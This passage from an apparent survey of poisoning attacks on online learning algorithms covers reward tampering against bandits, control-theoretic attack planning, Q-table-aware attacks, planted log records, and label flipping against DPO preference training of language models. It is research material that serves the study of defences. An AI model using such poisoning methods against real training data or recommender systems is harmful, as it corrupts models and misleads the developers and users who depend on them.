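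The same calculation for the earlier example, with averages of 0.7 and 0.5 and a million rounds, gives 56 zeros per arm and then about 56 ones for the target. Against this version of UCB, the attacker needs to alter only about 170 rounds, by at most 1 each. That is less than the 1,100 for an attacker who waits for each choice and lowers the best arm to 0.3, and far less than 400,000. Those larger figures were for one particular plan, and an attacker who knows how the learner uses its records can find a plan that requires less tampering.

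In general, the attack on UCB or Thompson sampling requires on the order of $K\log T/\mu^2$ altered rounds, where μ is the target's true average, so a target with a lower average takes more altered rounds to promote. For ε-greedy with a fixed exploration rate ε, the number of altered rounds is of order Tε/μ + K, up to logarithms. The attacker has to know which algorithm it faces to set the lengths of the two phases. It also needs the arms' averages, which it can estimate from the honest rewards it sees while altering them. As with the reward attacks described earlier, Thompson sampling's random draws do not protect the learner from this attack.

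Xu and colleagues also prove that any mean-based learner with sublinear regret when not attacked has some problem on which an attacker can make its regret linear in T by altering a sublinear number of rounds.

This is compatible with the guarantees for the widened-interval algorithm, even though it also works from averages and counts. Suppose the learner in the 50,000-round example widens its intervals to allow for an attack budget of 100. The attack makes the target look better at first, but the learner keeps both arms. Ignoring noise, it drops the target after about 11,000 pulls of each arm, with a regret of about 1,100. Xu and colleagues' theorem lets the attacker use any budget that grows more slowly than T, including one larger than the learner has allowed for. Wang and colleagues state that their known-budget algorithms may have linear regret when the budget exceeds that allowance.

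The theorem does not apply to the layered algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues, because that algorithm is not mean-based. It keeps separate records for randomly selected rounds, so few of the 100 bad rounds at the start reach its slower copies. But its regret bound in this example is about ten times the number of rounds, before constants, so the bound guarantees nothing. Exp3 is not mean-based either, and its guarantee holds for any rewards that the attacker fixes before the algorithm draws an arm. With two arms and 50,000 rounds, the usual bound on its expected regret is about 690, and measuring regret on the honest rewards adds at most 200.

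## Planning an attack through the learner's update rule

In the two-phase attack, the attacker calculates beforehand how many zeros the learner will record for each arm and how long those zeros will keep the best arm's score down. Control theory offers general methods for such calculations. They apply to any system whose next state depends on its present state and on an input that someone can choose, including a learner with a known update rule.

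### The learner as a system to steer

Online gradient descent is a common update rule. After each data point, the learner moves its parameters θ a small step in the direction that lowers its loss on that point. If an attacker replaces the honest point $z_t$ with $a_t$, the parameters become

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla\ell(\theta_t, a_t),$$

where η is the learning rate. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, state the attacker's problem as

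$$\min\ \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left[\lambda\,g_{\text{nef}}(\theta_t) + g_{\text{per}}(z_t, a_t)\right].$$

| Term in control theory | In the attack |
|---|---|
| State | The learner's parameters $\theta_t$ and the honest point $z_t$ that has just arrived |
| Control | The altered point $a_t$ |
| Dynamics | The learner's update rule |
| Running cost | How far the parameters are from what the attacker wants ($g_{\text{nef}}$, weighted by λ), plus the size of the change ($g_{\text{per}}$) |
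| Disturbance | The honest points still to come |

The discount γ is slightly below 1, so later rounds count for a little less.

In a two-step example, the model has one parameter, θ, and its loss on a data point z is $\frac12(\theta - z)^2$. The gradient is θ − z, so with η = 0.5 each update moves θ halfway to the new point. The model starts at θ = 0, both honest points are 0, and the attacker wants θ to be 1. The attacker minimizes the undiscounted sum of the squared change to each point and four times the squared distance between θ and 1 after each update.

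A greedy attacker minimizes only the current round's cost. In the first round, that cost is $a_0^2 + 4(a_0/2 - 1)^2$, which is smallest at $a_0 = 1$.

An attacker who plans starts from the last round. Whatever $\theta_1$ turns out to be, the best second point is $a_1 = 1 - \theta_1/2$, and the second round then costs $(2-\theta_1)^2/2$. Since $\theta_1 = a_0/2$, the cost of both rounds is

$$a_0^2 + 4\left(\frac{a_0}{2} - 1\right)^2 + \frac12\left(2 - \frac{a_0}{2}\right)^2,$$

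which is smallest at $a_0 = 20/17$, or about 1.18.

| Attacker | First point | θ after it | Second point | θ after it | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 3.13 |
| Planning | 1.18 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 3.06 |

The planner makes a larger change first and a smaller one second, because the first change also affects the second round.

Planning saves only 2 percent here, but it matters much more when the learner adapts slowly over a long run. With η = 0.01 and λ = 10, θ settles at λη/(1 + λη), or about 0.09, under the greedy attacker, because each change the attacker makes moves θ by only a hundredth of that change in the current round. An attacker that gives all later rounds full weight would hold θ at λ/(1 + λ), or about 0.91. With γ = 0.99, the best level is 0.83.

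### Planning without knowing the future

The attacker in Zhang, Zhu and Lessard's paper knows the update rule, the learner's starting parameters and all the data so far, so it can compute the current parameters exactly. It may also have a sample of honest data from before the attack. It doesn't know which points will come next or the distribution that produces them.

Their first method makes a new plan in every round.

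1. The attacker draws an imaginary future of h points from the data it has seen.
2. An optimization program finds the h altered points that would cost least in that future.
3. The attacker uses only the first of them.
4. When the next honest point arrives, the attacker adds it to its data and returns to step 1.

Engineers call this model predictive control, and it is common in the car and oil industries. In the experiments, simulating one future per round was enough.

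The second method uses reinforcement learning. Before the attack, the attacker trains a neural network on simulated runs to turn the learner's parameters and the newest honest point into an altered point. Training doesn't need a formula for the update rule, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the method also suits an attacker who doesn't know the rule. Such an attacker would still have to read the learner's parameters in every round, because the network takes them as input.

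In one experiment, the data came from two groups centred at −1 and 1. The learner was a clustering algorithm whose two centres started at −2 and 2, and the attacker wanted them at −3 and 3. The attacker's total discounted costs over 500 rounds were:

| Attacker | Cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Greedy | 3,372 |
| Planning in every round | 1,265 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,267 |
| Planning with all future data known | 1,256 |

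The greedy attacker achieved so little because η, λ and γ had the same values as in the slow one-parameter model above. Both forward-looking attackers made large changes early and then needed only small ones to hold the centres in place.

The pattern was similar on ten real data sets. On seven of them, the planning attacker looked 80 rounds ahead and matched the attacker that knew the future. On the other three, Zhang and colleagues had it look only 20 rounds ahead to limit computing time, and the reinforcement-learning attacker did better than the planning one. In several runs, attacking left the attacker worse off than doing nothing for about the first 50 rounds, and better off only afterwards.

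Zhang and colleagues also bound how much the attacker loses by estimating the data distribution instead of knowing it, but the bound is too weak to be informative in their experiments, where attackers had about a thousand observations. With γ = 0.99 and a stream drawn from 200 distinct points, an attacker needs about 2.8 million observations before the bound, at 95 percent confidence, gives any information beyond the fact that costs are finite.

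### Which points to alter

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, earlier studied an attacker with more knowledge and a different limit. Their white-box attacker knows the algorithm, its settings, any defences and the entire data stream, including future points, in order. It can change at most K points, to any values within the valid range. A "semi-online" attacker targets only the classifier at the end of the stream, while a "fully-online" attacker targets the classifier's errors throughout.

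An altered point affects the final parameters through every later update. The attacker can therefore compute its influence with the chain rule, multiplying the derivatives of all the updates in between. In the one-parameter model, the influence of point t on the final θ is

$$\eta_t\prod_{s=t+1}^{T}(1-\eta_s).$$

With a constant learning rate of 0.01 and 400 points, the first point has about 2 percent as much influence as the last, because each update slightly reduces the effect of earlier points. If the learning rate falls like 0.25/t, the tenth point has about 32 times as much influence as the thousandth, because later updates are much smaller.

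Wang and Chaudhuri found the same pattern with linear classifiers on four data sets. The semi-online attacks mostly altered points near the end of the stream when the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, and points near the start when it fell quickly. For the fully-online goal, early points were generally more useful at any learning rate, because they affect more of the classifiers learned along the way. One attack for this goal alters a block of points at the start to teach the learner the wrong classifier, then alters points at regular intervals to keep it from recovering.

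These attacks did more damage than flipping labels or an attack that ignored the order of the data. Learners with fast-falling learning rates were the most vulnerable. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest averaging the parameters over many rounds so that no classifier depends on a few points, but they did not test this defence.

### When a label attack takes hold

A greedy attacker can do nearly as well as a planner if it gives the next round enough weight. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, show this for an attacker who alters labels. A model called the teacher supplies honest labels $y$, and a model called the student learns from them by gradient descent. The attacker passes on

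$$(1-a)\,y + a\,y^*,$$

where $y^*$ is the label it wants the student to learn and a sets the strength of the change. The cost of a change is proportional to $Ca^2$, so a low C means a strong attacker.

Their greedy attacker multiplies the student's error in the next round by D/η, where D is the number of inputs. The student takes roughly D/η updates to forget what it has learned. In the one-parameter model, the equivalent weight is 1/η, which changes the greedy attacker's final level from λη/(1 + λη) to λ/(1 + λ), the best level in the long run. The greedy attacker of Zhang, Zhu and Lessard failed because it lacked this weight.

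For a linear student that receives its data in very large batches, Margiotta and colleagues solve the problem exactly. The student's weights settle at

$$w = w_{\text{teacher}} + d\,(w_{\text{target}} - w_{\text{teacher}}), \qquad d = \frac{1}{C+1}.$$

Suppose the attacker wants every classification reversed, so that $w_{\text{target}} = -w_{\text{teacher}}$. The student's weights are then (1 − 2d) times the teacher's. At C = 1.1 this factor is about 0.05, and the student still classifies everything correctly because only the sign of its score matters. At C = 0.9 the factor is about −0.05, and the student gets everything wrong. Accuracy drops from 100 percent to 0 as C falls below 1, although the weights change smoothly. Monitoring accuracy alone would give no warning at C = 1.1, even though the scores have already shrunk by 95 percent.

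Smaller batches help the attacker. If it applies the same a to all P labels in a batch, then for normally distributed inputs the greedy attack gives

$$d = \frac{1}{\frac{P}{P+2}\,C + 1}.$$

At C = 1, d is 0.75 for single points and 0.55 for batches of ten. With single points, the attacker can make larger changes where they have the most effect, whereas a single change for a whole batch has to suit the average. An attacker who can choose a different value of a for each label gets the single-point result at any batch size. If the attacker can alter only half the labels in each large batch, the critical value of C falls from 1 to 0.5, so the attacker must be stronger. With small batches, accuracy also falls gradually instead of all at once.

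Margiotta and colleagues then attacked four kinds of image classifier, from logistic regression to deep networks that retrained only their last layer. The classifiers had to tell handwritten 1s from 7s or cats from dogs. Accuracy collapsed in every case once the attack was strong enough. The classifiers had no defences, and the labels could take any value between the two classes. This let the attacker shift labels slightly, which is impossible when the only labels are "click" and "no click".

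### Following a learner's Q-table

In reinforcement learning, the internal state that the attacker tracks may be a table. Q-learning, a standard method, stores a number Q(s, a) for each situation s and action a. The number estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and choosing the best actions afterwards. When an action earns the reward r and leads to situation s′, the learner updates one entry:

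$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

A Q-learner usually takes the action with the highest table entry for its current situation and occasionally tries another. Suppose the entry for the chosen action is 2, the highest entry for the next situation is 4, the learning rate α is 0.1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A reward of 1 raises the chosen action's entry to 2.26. If an attacker lowers that reward by 3, to −2, the entry falls to 1.96 instead.

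*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) compares two attackers who want the learner to adopt a particular policy. Both can change each reward by a limited amount. The non-adaptive attacker bases its changes only on the state, the action and the next state, so it can write them down in advance. The adaptive attacker also takes into account what the learner has learned so far, which for Q-learning is the current Q-table.

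If the limit on the attacker's changes is low enough, the learner is provably safe from attack. When the limit is above a second, higher threshold, attacks are feasible. Under mild conditions, an adaptive attack then needs a number of steps polynomial in the number of situations the learner can face, whereas a non-adaptive attack needs exponentially many.

A corridor shows how such a difference can arise. A learner walks through 20 rooms in a row, where "forward" leads to the next room and "back" returns it to the first. The attacker wants it to prefer "back" in every room. A non-adaptive attacker might reward "back" everywhere. The learner soon comes to prefer "back" in the first room, and from then on it reaches room 20 only by trying "forward" 19 times in a row. Even if it chose by tossing a coin, that would happen about once in 524,000 attempts, and each extra room would double the number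 of attempts.

An attacker who can see the Q-table first rewards "forward" until the learner walks to the end. The attacker then rewards "back" in room 20 until the table shows that the learner prefers it there, and repeats this in room 19 and each earlier room down to the first. The learner doesn't return to finished rooms, so their entries don't change. If each room takes m visits, this backward phase takes at most about 400m steps.

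An attacker can also target such a learner without reading the table. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* gives an attack for attackers who start without knowledge of the learner or its environment and observe only the learners' actions. The attack provably comes close to the best white-box attack known at the time, although it works on a sequence of learners instead of a single one.

### Altering a stored log

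The attackers so far react to the learner round by round. An attacker who gets into the site's database once, before an update, has to make all its changes together. Liu and Shroff treat this case as an optimization problem. The learner has stored T rewards, and the attacker adds $\epsilon_t$ to each of them:

$$\min\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(a_{T+1} = \text{target}) \ge 1-\delta.$$

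The stored log fixes how often the learner has chosen each arm, so UCB's bonuses are constants. Requiring the target to have the highest score is then a linear condition on the changes. Minimizing the squared size of the changes under this condition is a convex problem, so standard software can reliably find the best solution. For ε-greedy the condition is the same without the bonuses. There is no simple formula for the probability that Thompson sampling chooses the target, so Liu and Shroff add up the probabilities that each rival's draw beats the target's and keep the sum below δ, which is also a convex condition.

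Suppose an ε-greedy learner has 900 rewards for a rival and 100 for the target, and the target's average is 0.2 too low for the learner to pick it when exploiting. The attack with the smallest sum of squared changes lowers each of the rival's rewards by 0.02 and raises each of the target's by 0.18. The target's average moves more because changing it means altering fewer rewards.

Liu and Shroff ran 1,000 trials with five arms and 1,000 stored rewards, and every attack succeeded. The attacks changed the rewards by less than 10 percent for ε-greedy, 5 percent for Thompson sampling and 2 percent for UCB, measured as the length of the vector of changes divided by the length of the vector of original rewards. UCB was probably the easiest to attack because it tries whichever arm has the highest score, which keeps the arms' scores close together. The figure for Thompson sampling may be too low because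 the paper's formula for the algorithm divides each arm's average reward by σ². At the simulation's noise level, this multiplies the gaps between arms by 100, so the target needs a much smaller lead to be almost certain to be chosen.

These programs guarantee only the learner's next choice. After that, honest rewards start to correct the record.

### Planting records that last

An attacker may be able to add records but not change existing ones. Zeng and colleagues, in their 2025 work on fake data injection, study an attacker who creates fake users while the learner is running. Each fake record must name an arm and a reward in the valid range. Under UCB, a low fake rating reduces both a rival arm's average and its exploration bonus. If the rival has 100 ratings that average 0.8, adding 100 ratings of 0 cuts its average to 0.4 and shrinks its bonus by 29 percent.

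One version of the attack, Simultaneous Injection, uses fake rewards of limited size to cause the exponential suppression described earlier. Another, Periodic Bounded Injection, repeats smaller injections at intervals, for attackers who can add only a few records at a time. In both versions, the total amount injected grows more slowly than T.

The warm-start attack in *Beyond Reward Suppression* must finish before launch. Zeng and colleagues assume the attacker sees the honest log and knows the learner's policy, the number of rounds T and the valid range of rewards. The attacker's fake records must keep the target ahead through all the honest data that follows.

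The attacker has to promote the target if its true average is close to the lowest possible reward. Suppose the lowest reward is 0 and nobody ever clicks on the target. If the attacker only plants zeros for the rivals, UCB prefers whichever arm has fewer records, so the attacker must plant about as many fake records for each rival as the target will have honest ones by the end. With nine rivals and a million rounds, the attacker would need about nine million fake records.

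The attacker does better if it also plants favourable records that keep the target's score at some level ρ above the minimum. A rival whose record contains only zeros stays below ρ if its bonus does, which takes $9\sigma^2\log T/\rho^2$ records. Keeping the target's average at ρ after T honest zeros takes about Tρ/R favourable records, where R is the width of the reward range. With K arms, the total is

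$$\frac{T\rho}{R} + \frac{9\sigma^2(K-1)\log T}{\rho^2}.$$

As ρ increases, the first term grows and the second shrinks. At the best ρ, the first is exactly twice the second, and both are of order $T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$. If the rewards are clicks and there are ten articles and a million rounds, the best ρ is about 0.08. The attacker then plants about 82,000 clicks on the target and 41,000 non-clicks spread over the rivals.

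Zeng and colleagues prove that no attack can do much better for a target this close to the minimum. Any attack that uses nearly the fewest possible records must use about two thirds of them on the target. A target with a click rate of 0.30 needs no promotion, since its honest record already keeps its score high. The attacker then needs only about 3,100 non-clicks for the rivals, and this number grows like K log T.

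An attacker who can act only before launch is still at a disadvantage, even if they know the algorithm. In the earlier example with two articles, click rates of 0.10 and 0.04, and a million rounds, an attacker who could delete clicks during the run had to delete only about 1,500 on the better article, because the other non-clicks came from the visitors themselves. An attacker who can only plant records before launch has to plant about 19,000.

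In an experiment with film ratings, the attacker's target was *Glitter*, which only 11 of 669 viewers had rated at least four out of five. After the attack, UCB chose it in every round of every run. Under a comparison attack that only lowered the other films' rewards as they arrived, UCB still chose those films in nearly half of the one million rounds.

The honest log in this experiment contained only five records for each of ten films, so the attacker would have to hide more than 100,000 fake records among 50 real ones. Anyone who counted the site's records would notice. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a small honest log and a learner that trusts all of it. A larger log would make the averages harder to shift, but it would also help the attacker by shrinking the rivals' bonuses, so its overall effect is unclear.

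### Flipping labels when the training objective is known

A stored log can also consist of human judgments. Developers often train language models on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model directly on such a log. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies an attacker who can only swap which answer is marked as better.

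They assume a simplified model whose parameters θ act linearly on a list of features of each answer. For pair i, let $\Delta\psi_i$ be the difference between the two answers' features, $o_i$ the label (+1 or −1), and $h_i = \Delta\psi_i^\top(\theta-\theta_\mu)$, where $\theta_\mu$ describes the model before training. The loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(o_i\beta h_i)$, where σ is the logistic function and β a setting. Its gradient before and after a flip is

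$$-o_i\beta\,\sigma(-o_i\beta h_i)\,\Delta\psi_i \quad\text{and}\quad o_i\beta\,\sigma(o_i\beta h_i)\,\Delta\psi_i.$$

Since σ(u) + σ(−u) = 1, the difference is always $o_i\beta\Delta\psi_i$, whatever the value of θ.

Each flip therefore shifts the loss gradient by a fixed vector the attacker can compute beforehand. To make training end at chosen parameters θ†, the attacker needs a set of flips whose shifts add up to $-g^\dagger$, where $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the honest loss at θ†. The attacker doesn't need to track the learner's state during training, because DPO here trains to the minimum of its loss and the order of the data doesn't matter.

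Finding the set of labels to flip is still difficult because each label is either flipped or left alone. Even deciding whether a suitable set exists is computationally hard in general. Yang and colleagues give two methods, one based on lattice reduction (a technique from number theory) and one that picks flips one at a time. They also prove that an exact attack needs at least $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert/(2\beta)$ flips. If the gradient has length 40 and β is 0.1, the attack needs at least 200 flips.

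Real language models don't fit the linear assumption, so the push from a flip depends on θ. The attacker could still compute the pushes at θ†, but training might end somewhere else because the loss would no longer have a single minimum.

### What the algorithm does not reveal

Knowing the future data barely helped the attacker in the clustering experiment by Zhang, Zhu and Lessard. The attacker's total penalty was 1,256 with that knowledge and 1,265 when planning from past data. The difference was small because the stream came from a fixed distribution, so any typical sequence drawn from it was as good for planning as the real one.

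Not knowing future inputs hurts an attacker more when it can alter only a few inputs and wants to pick the most vulnerable ones. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (2021) studies an attacker who watches a stream of inputs on their way to a model and may attack k of them. The attacker must decide whether to attack each input as it passes and cannot go back. Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker doesn't have this difficulty because it sees the whole stream in advance.

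The task resembles the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. The strategy most likely to select the best candidate is to reject roughly the first 37 percent, then accept the next one who is better than all of those. An attacker with one attack and 1,000 inputs would let 368 pass, then attack the next input that looks more vulnerable than any of them. This would hit the most vulnerable input about 37 percent of the time.

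For an attacker allowed several attacks, *Online Adversarial Attacks* proposes VIRTUAL+, which is the best possible single-threshold algorithm when the number of attacks is below five. The paper also analyses a harder version in which the attacker has only noisy estimates of how vulnerable each input is. Full access to the model would remove that noise, but in the example with one attack, the chance of picking the best input would still be about 37 percent. The chance would rise to about 58 percent if the attacker also knew how vulnerability was distributed across inputs, but learning that distribution would require a large sample of earlier data.

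## Attacks that work without knowing the algorithm

An attacker who can alter rewards often doesn't need to know the learner's algorithm. If the attacker makes a worse arm look best, a learner that reliably finds the best arm will choose that one instead, and its regret guarantee limits how long this takes.

### How a regret guarantee helps the attacker

As in the earlier example of a table of false losses, the learner's regret bound applies to the false problem that the attacker presents. Suppose the target beats every other arm by at least g per round in that problem. If the learner's expected regret on it is at most R, and N is the number of rounds in which it chooses another arm, then

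$$g\,\mathbb{E}[N] \le R, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}[N] \le \frac{R}{g}.$$

If the attacker leaves the target's rewards alone, it changes rewards only in those N rounds. When no single change exceeds c, the expected total change is at most cR/g, so a learner with a better guarantee (a smaller R) can be attacked with less total change. For a learner with R = 1,000 over a million rounds, a margin of 0.5 and changes of at most 1, the bound is 2,000.

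The argument works only if the learner's guarantee covers the false problem. UCB's guarantee assumes that each arm's average reward stays the same, and LinUCB's assumes that each arm's weights do. If the attacker adjusts its changes as it learns more, the false problem drifts and those guarantees no longer apply. Exp3's guarantee allows losses to drift but requires them to stay between 0 and 1.

The attacker must also know how far to lower the other arms' rewards. If rewards have a known minimum and the target arm's average reward is above it, the attacker can report the minimum for every other arm and needs no estimates. Without a known minimum, the attacker has to estimate the arms' average rewards and adjust how much it changes the rewards as those estimates improve.

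These attacks also work against robust learners, but they require larger total changes to the rewards. In the earlier example, the arms' averages are 0.7 and 0.5, and the attacker lowers the first to 0.3. A learner whose intervals are widened to tolerate a total change of 1,100 drops the better arm only after trying it about 17,000 times. The attacker lowers the reward by 0.4 on each try, for a total of about 6,700, compared with about 790 against ordinary elimination. The learner's guarantee doesn't prevent this because the total is six times what the learner allowed for.

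### Estimating how far to lower a rival

Liu and Shroff designed an online attack for rewards without a known minimum, which they call Adaptive attack by Constant Estimation (ACE). The attacker keeps the honest average of every arm. When the learner chooses a rival i, the attacker subtracts

$$\alpha = \max\bigl(\hat\mu_i - \hat\mu_\dagger + \beta(N_i) + \beta(N_\dagger),\ 0\bigr),$$

where β is the same margin of error as in Jun and colleagues' attack on ε-greedy. The two margins keep the probability of ever subtracting less than the true gap to at most δ. The attacker needs to know the noise level but not the algorithm.

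Suppose the rival's average is 1, the target's is 0, the noise level is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. After one reward from each arm, both margins are 0.31. If the unaltered rewards are 1 and 0, the attacker subtracts 1.62, and the learner receives −0.62 for the rival. After 100 rewards from the rival and 10,000 from the target, the margins are 0.053 and 0.007, and the attacker subtracts about 1.06.

Liu and Shroff state that if the learner has logarithmic regret with probability at least 1 − δ, ACE succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2δ, and the total change it makes to the rewards is of order log T. This total matches that of the oracle attack, which uses the true averages, apart from an extra term for estimation error.

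The claim that this holds for any such learner is too strong, as Garcelon and colleagues point out, because the altered rewards drift. In the example, the rival's altered rewards rise from −0.62 to about −0.06, which is more than five times the noise level. A learner could watch for changes of that size and choose arms at random once it finds one. It would almost never find one in honest data, so its regret there would stay low, but ACE could not steer it.

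The logarithmic cost is also doubtful. The oracle attack keeps every rival at least ε below the target, but ACE's margin shrinks towards zero as the estimates improve. After N tries, the rival's altered average is roughly 2β(N) below the target's. UCB stays away from the rival only while this exceeds its exploration bonus:

$$2\beta(N) > 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad 8\log\frac{\pi^2KN^2}{3\delta} > 9\log t.$$

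N must therefore grow roughly like $t^{9/16}$. That is still a vanishing share of rounds, so the attack on UCB succeeds, but the attack cost grows faster than log T. When ε-greedy exploits, it compares only averages, so even a tiny margin keeps it from choosing the rival.

Liu and Shroff found the same difference in simulations that compared ACE with Jun and colleagues' attacks over 100,000 rounds with two arms. ACE changed the rewards slightly more in total against ε-greedy and much more against UCB. They used a version of the UCB attack for an attacker who doesn't know the number of rounds in advance, so its advantage came from knowing the algorithm, not the length of the run.

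### Steering a learner whose visitors differ

On a news site, the target arm has to look best for every visitor. Garcelon and colleagues assume that every arm's expected reward is above 0 and at most 1 in every context. In the first version of their reward attack, whenever the learner chooses a non-target arm, the attacker replaces the real reward with random noise that averages 0.

The false problem is stationary. It is also still linear, because a reward of zero for every visitor is a weighted sum with all weights equal to zero. A no-regret learner for linear contextual bandits therefore keeps its guarantee. If there is one target arm and its reward is at least ν for every visitor, each choice of another arm adds at least ν to the learner's regret in the false problem, so a learner with regret R makes at most R/ν such choices. For LinUCB, Garcelon and colleagues bound the number of these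 choices by a multiple of log² T.

The second version adapts ACE to contexts. For the current visitor, let $\ell$ be the lowest plausible reward of the target and u the highest plausible reward of the chosen arm, both estimated from honest data. The attacker adds

$$\max\bigl(-1,\ \min(0,\ (1-\gamma)\,\ell - u)\bigr)$$

to the reward. Suppose the target would earn between 0.30 and 0.40 from this visitor, the chosen arm between 0.60 and 0.80, and γ is 0.22. The attacker then lowers the reward by about 0.57, so an honest reward of 0.70 becomes 0.13.

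The factor 1 − γ gives the attack a lasting margin that ACE lacks. When Garcelon and colleagues moved γ towards zero, the learner chose the target much less often. The altered rewards still drift as the estimates improve, so the attack has no general guarantee against stochastic learners. Garcelon and colleagues say a similar attack on LinUCB has a provable logarithmic cost, even if rewards are unbounded, because the proof can use LinUCB's own rule.

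They tested both versions on 40 random problems per data set, each with a million rounds and one target arm. The learners included Exp4, a relative of Exp3 that learns which of several advisers ("experts") to follow. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which each learner chose the target arm under no attack, the noise replacement and the estimated changes.

| Learner | Synthetic | Jester | MovieLens |
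|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 8.7 / 99.6 / 99.6 | 2.4 / 86.2 / 92.1 | 2.5 / 93.2 / 94.5 |
| ε-greedy | 11.1 / 99.98 / 99.98 | 2.2 / 99.96 / 99.98 | 0.3 / 99.9 / 99.98 |
| Linear Thompson sampling | 9.2 / 97.8 / 99.9 | 2.3 / 78.5 / 97.7 | 3.0 / 84.6 / 99.0 |
| Exp4 | 9.4 / 99.4 / 99.3 | 2.9 / 98.8 / 98.9 | 1.8 / 93.4 / 93.6 |

Garcelon and colleagues summarize the synthetic results as over 97.8 percent for noise replacement and over 99.4 percent for estimated changes, though Exp4 is slightly below the latter. On the two real data sets, the average was over 94 percent. They put the worst case at over 77 percent, for Thompson sampling under noise replacement.

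The version without a general proof usually did as well as the version with one, or better. One likely reason is that early estimates are imprecise, so the attacker subtracts up to 1 and can push a rival's average well below zero. A negative average would be impossible on a site that counts clicks.

The result for Exp4 covers both versions of the attack, since Exp4's guarantee doesn't require rewards to be stationary. The attack needs one expert to recommend the target almost all the time. Exp4 can only choose arms that some expert recommends, so if no expert favoured the target, making it look best would not be enough. In the experiments, one of the ten experts always recommended the target, one gave the best advice, and the other eight chose at random.

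### When the learner is built for hostile losses

Ma and Zhou show that the general argument works especially well against algorithms like Exp3, which are designed for hostile losses, because their guarantees cover any losses in the allowed range. The attacker doesn't know which algorithm it faces or what losses are coming. It knows only the learner's regret rate, the number α such that regret is at most $MT^\alpha$ for some constant M. For Exp3, α is one half. The attacker sees the chosen arm and its loss, and may replace the loss with any number between 0 and 1. The environment fixes the true losses in advance.

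If the target arm's loss never exceeds 1 − ρ for some ρ > 0, the attacker leaves that loss unchanged and reports a loss of 1 for every other arm. The target's loss is then at least ρ lower than any other arm's in each round. The learner chooses other arms at most $MT^\alpha/\rho$ times on average, and the expected attack cost has the same bound. The attack does not use the regret rate.

Ma and Zhou tested the attack on Exp3 with two arms, where the target arm always had a loss of 0.5 and the other arm a loss of 0. Without the attack, Exp3 chose the target in about 14,500 of a million rounds. Under attack, it chose the other arm in about 15,000 rounds and the target in the rest. The two counts are close because the arms' losses appear to differ by 0.5 in both cases, so Exp3 tries the worse-looking arm about equally often.

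The harder case is a target that loses 1 in every round. The attacker cannot make any rival look worse than that, so it has to lower the target's loss slightly almost every time the learner chooses it. In round t, Ma and Zhou let the attacker reduce the target's loss to at most $1 - t^{-s}$, so that the margin shrinks over time. The smallest margin in T rounds is $T^{-s}$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[N] \le \frac{MT^\alpha}{T^{-s}} = MT^{\alpha+s}, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^T t^{-s} \approx \frac{T^{1-s}}{1-s}.$$

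The first expression bounds the total amount by which the attacker raises the rivals' losses, and the second bounds the total amount by which it lowers the target's. A faster-shrinking margin reduces the second amount, but the learner then chooses the rivals more often. The two bounds grow at the same rate when s = (1 − α)/2, and the total change to the losses is then of order $T^{(1+\alpha)/2}$. Against Exp3, the margin is 0.1 in round 10,000 and 0.03 in round one million, and the total change grows like $T^{3/4}$.

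In a test where the rival's loss was 0, this attack made Exp3 choose the target in 92.4 percent of a million rounds. It changed the losses by a total of about 114,000, around two thirds of which came from raising the rival's loss. With a margin that shrank more slowly (s = 0.1), Exp3 chose the target in 98.1 percent of rounds, but the total change was larger.

Ma and Zhou ran the same tests on ExpRb, a robust version of Exp3 from 2020 that allows for a fixed attack budget. These are the results for a million rounds:

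| Learner | Target loses 0.5: target chosen | Attack cost | Target loses 1: target chosen | Attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | 98.5% | 14,500 | 92.4% | 114,000 |
| ExpRb, allowing for 1,000 | 98.3% | 17,300 | 89.7% | 140,000 |
| ExpRb, allowing for 15,800 | 89.7% | 103,000 | 66.5% | 362,000 |
| ExpRb, allowing for 251,000 | 63.2% | 368,000 | 50.7% | 515,000 |

Ma and Zhou conclude that ExpRb fails to stop the attack, but its guarantee never applied because the attacker used more corruption in every row than the learner had allowed for. With the largest allowance and the harder target, the learner chose the target about half the time, and the attacker needed more than 0.5 of corruption per round. That is weak evidence that the attacker controlled the learner, although a learner this cautious may not be of much use to its owner.

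Ma and Zhou also prove that any attack that works on every learner with regret of order $T^\alpha$ must cost at least that order against one of them. Their example is Exp3 with a low learning rate, $\eta = T^{-\alpha}$ up to a constant. With K arms and equal starting probabilities, the expected number of times it chooses arm i satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[N_i] \ge \frac{T}{K} - \eta T\,\mathbb{E}[S_i],$$

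where $S_i$ is the total loss it receives from that arm. If the arm's true loss is always 0, the attacker has to supply all of $S_i$. Making the learner abandon the arm therefore costs about $1/(K\eta)$, or $T^\alpha/K$. With two arms, a million rounds and α = 1/2, this is 500.

The bound matches the cost of the attack when the target's loss stays clearly below 1. For the harder case, Ma and Zhou leave open a gap between $T^\alpha$ and $T^{(1+\alpha)/2}$. The bound does not depend on what the attacker knows. Even an attacker who had the slow learner's code and learning rate would have to incur a cost of about $T^\alpha/K$, so this part of the cost comes from the learner's slowness.

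### Learning the victim from its choices

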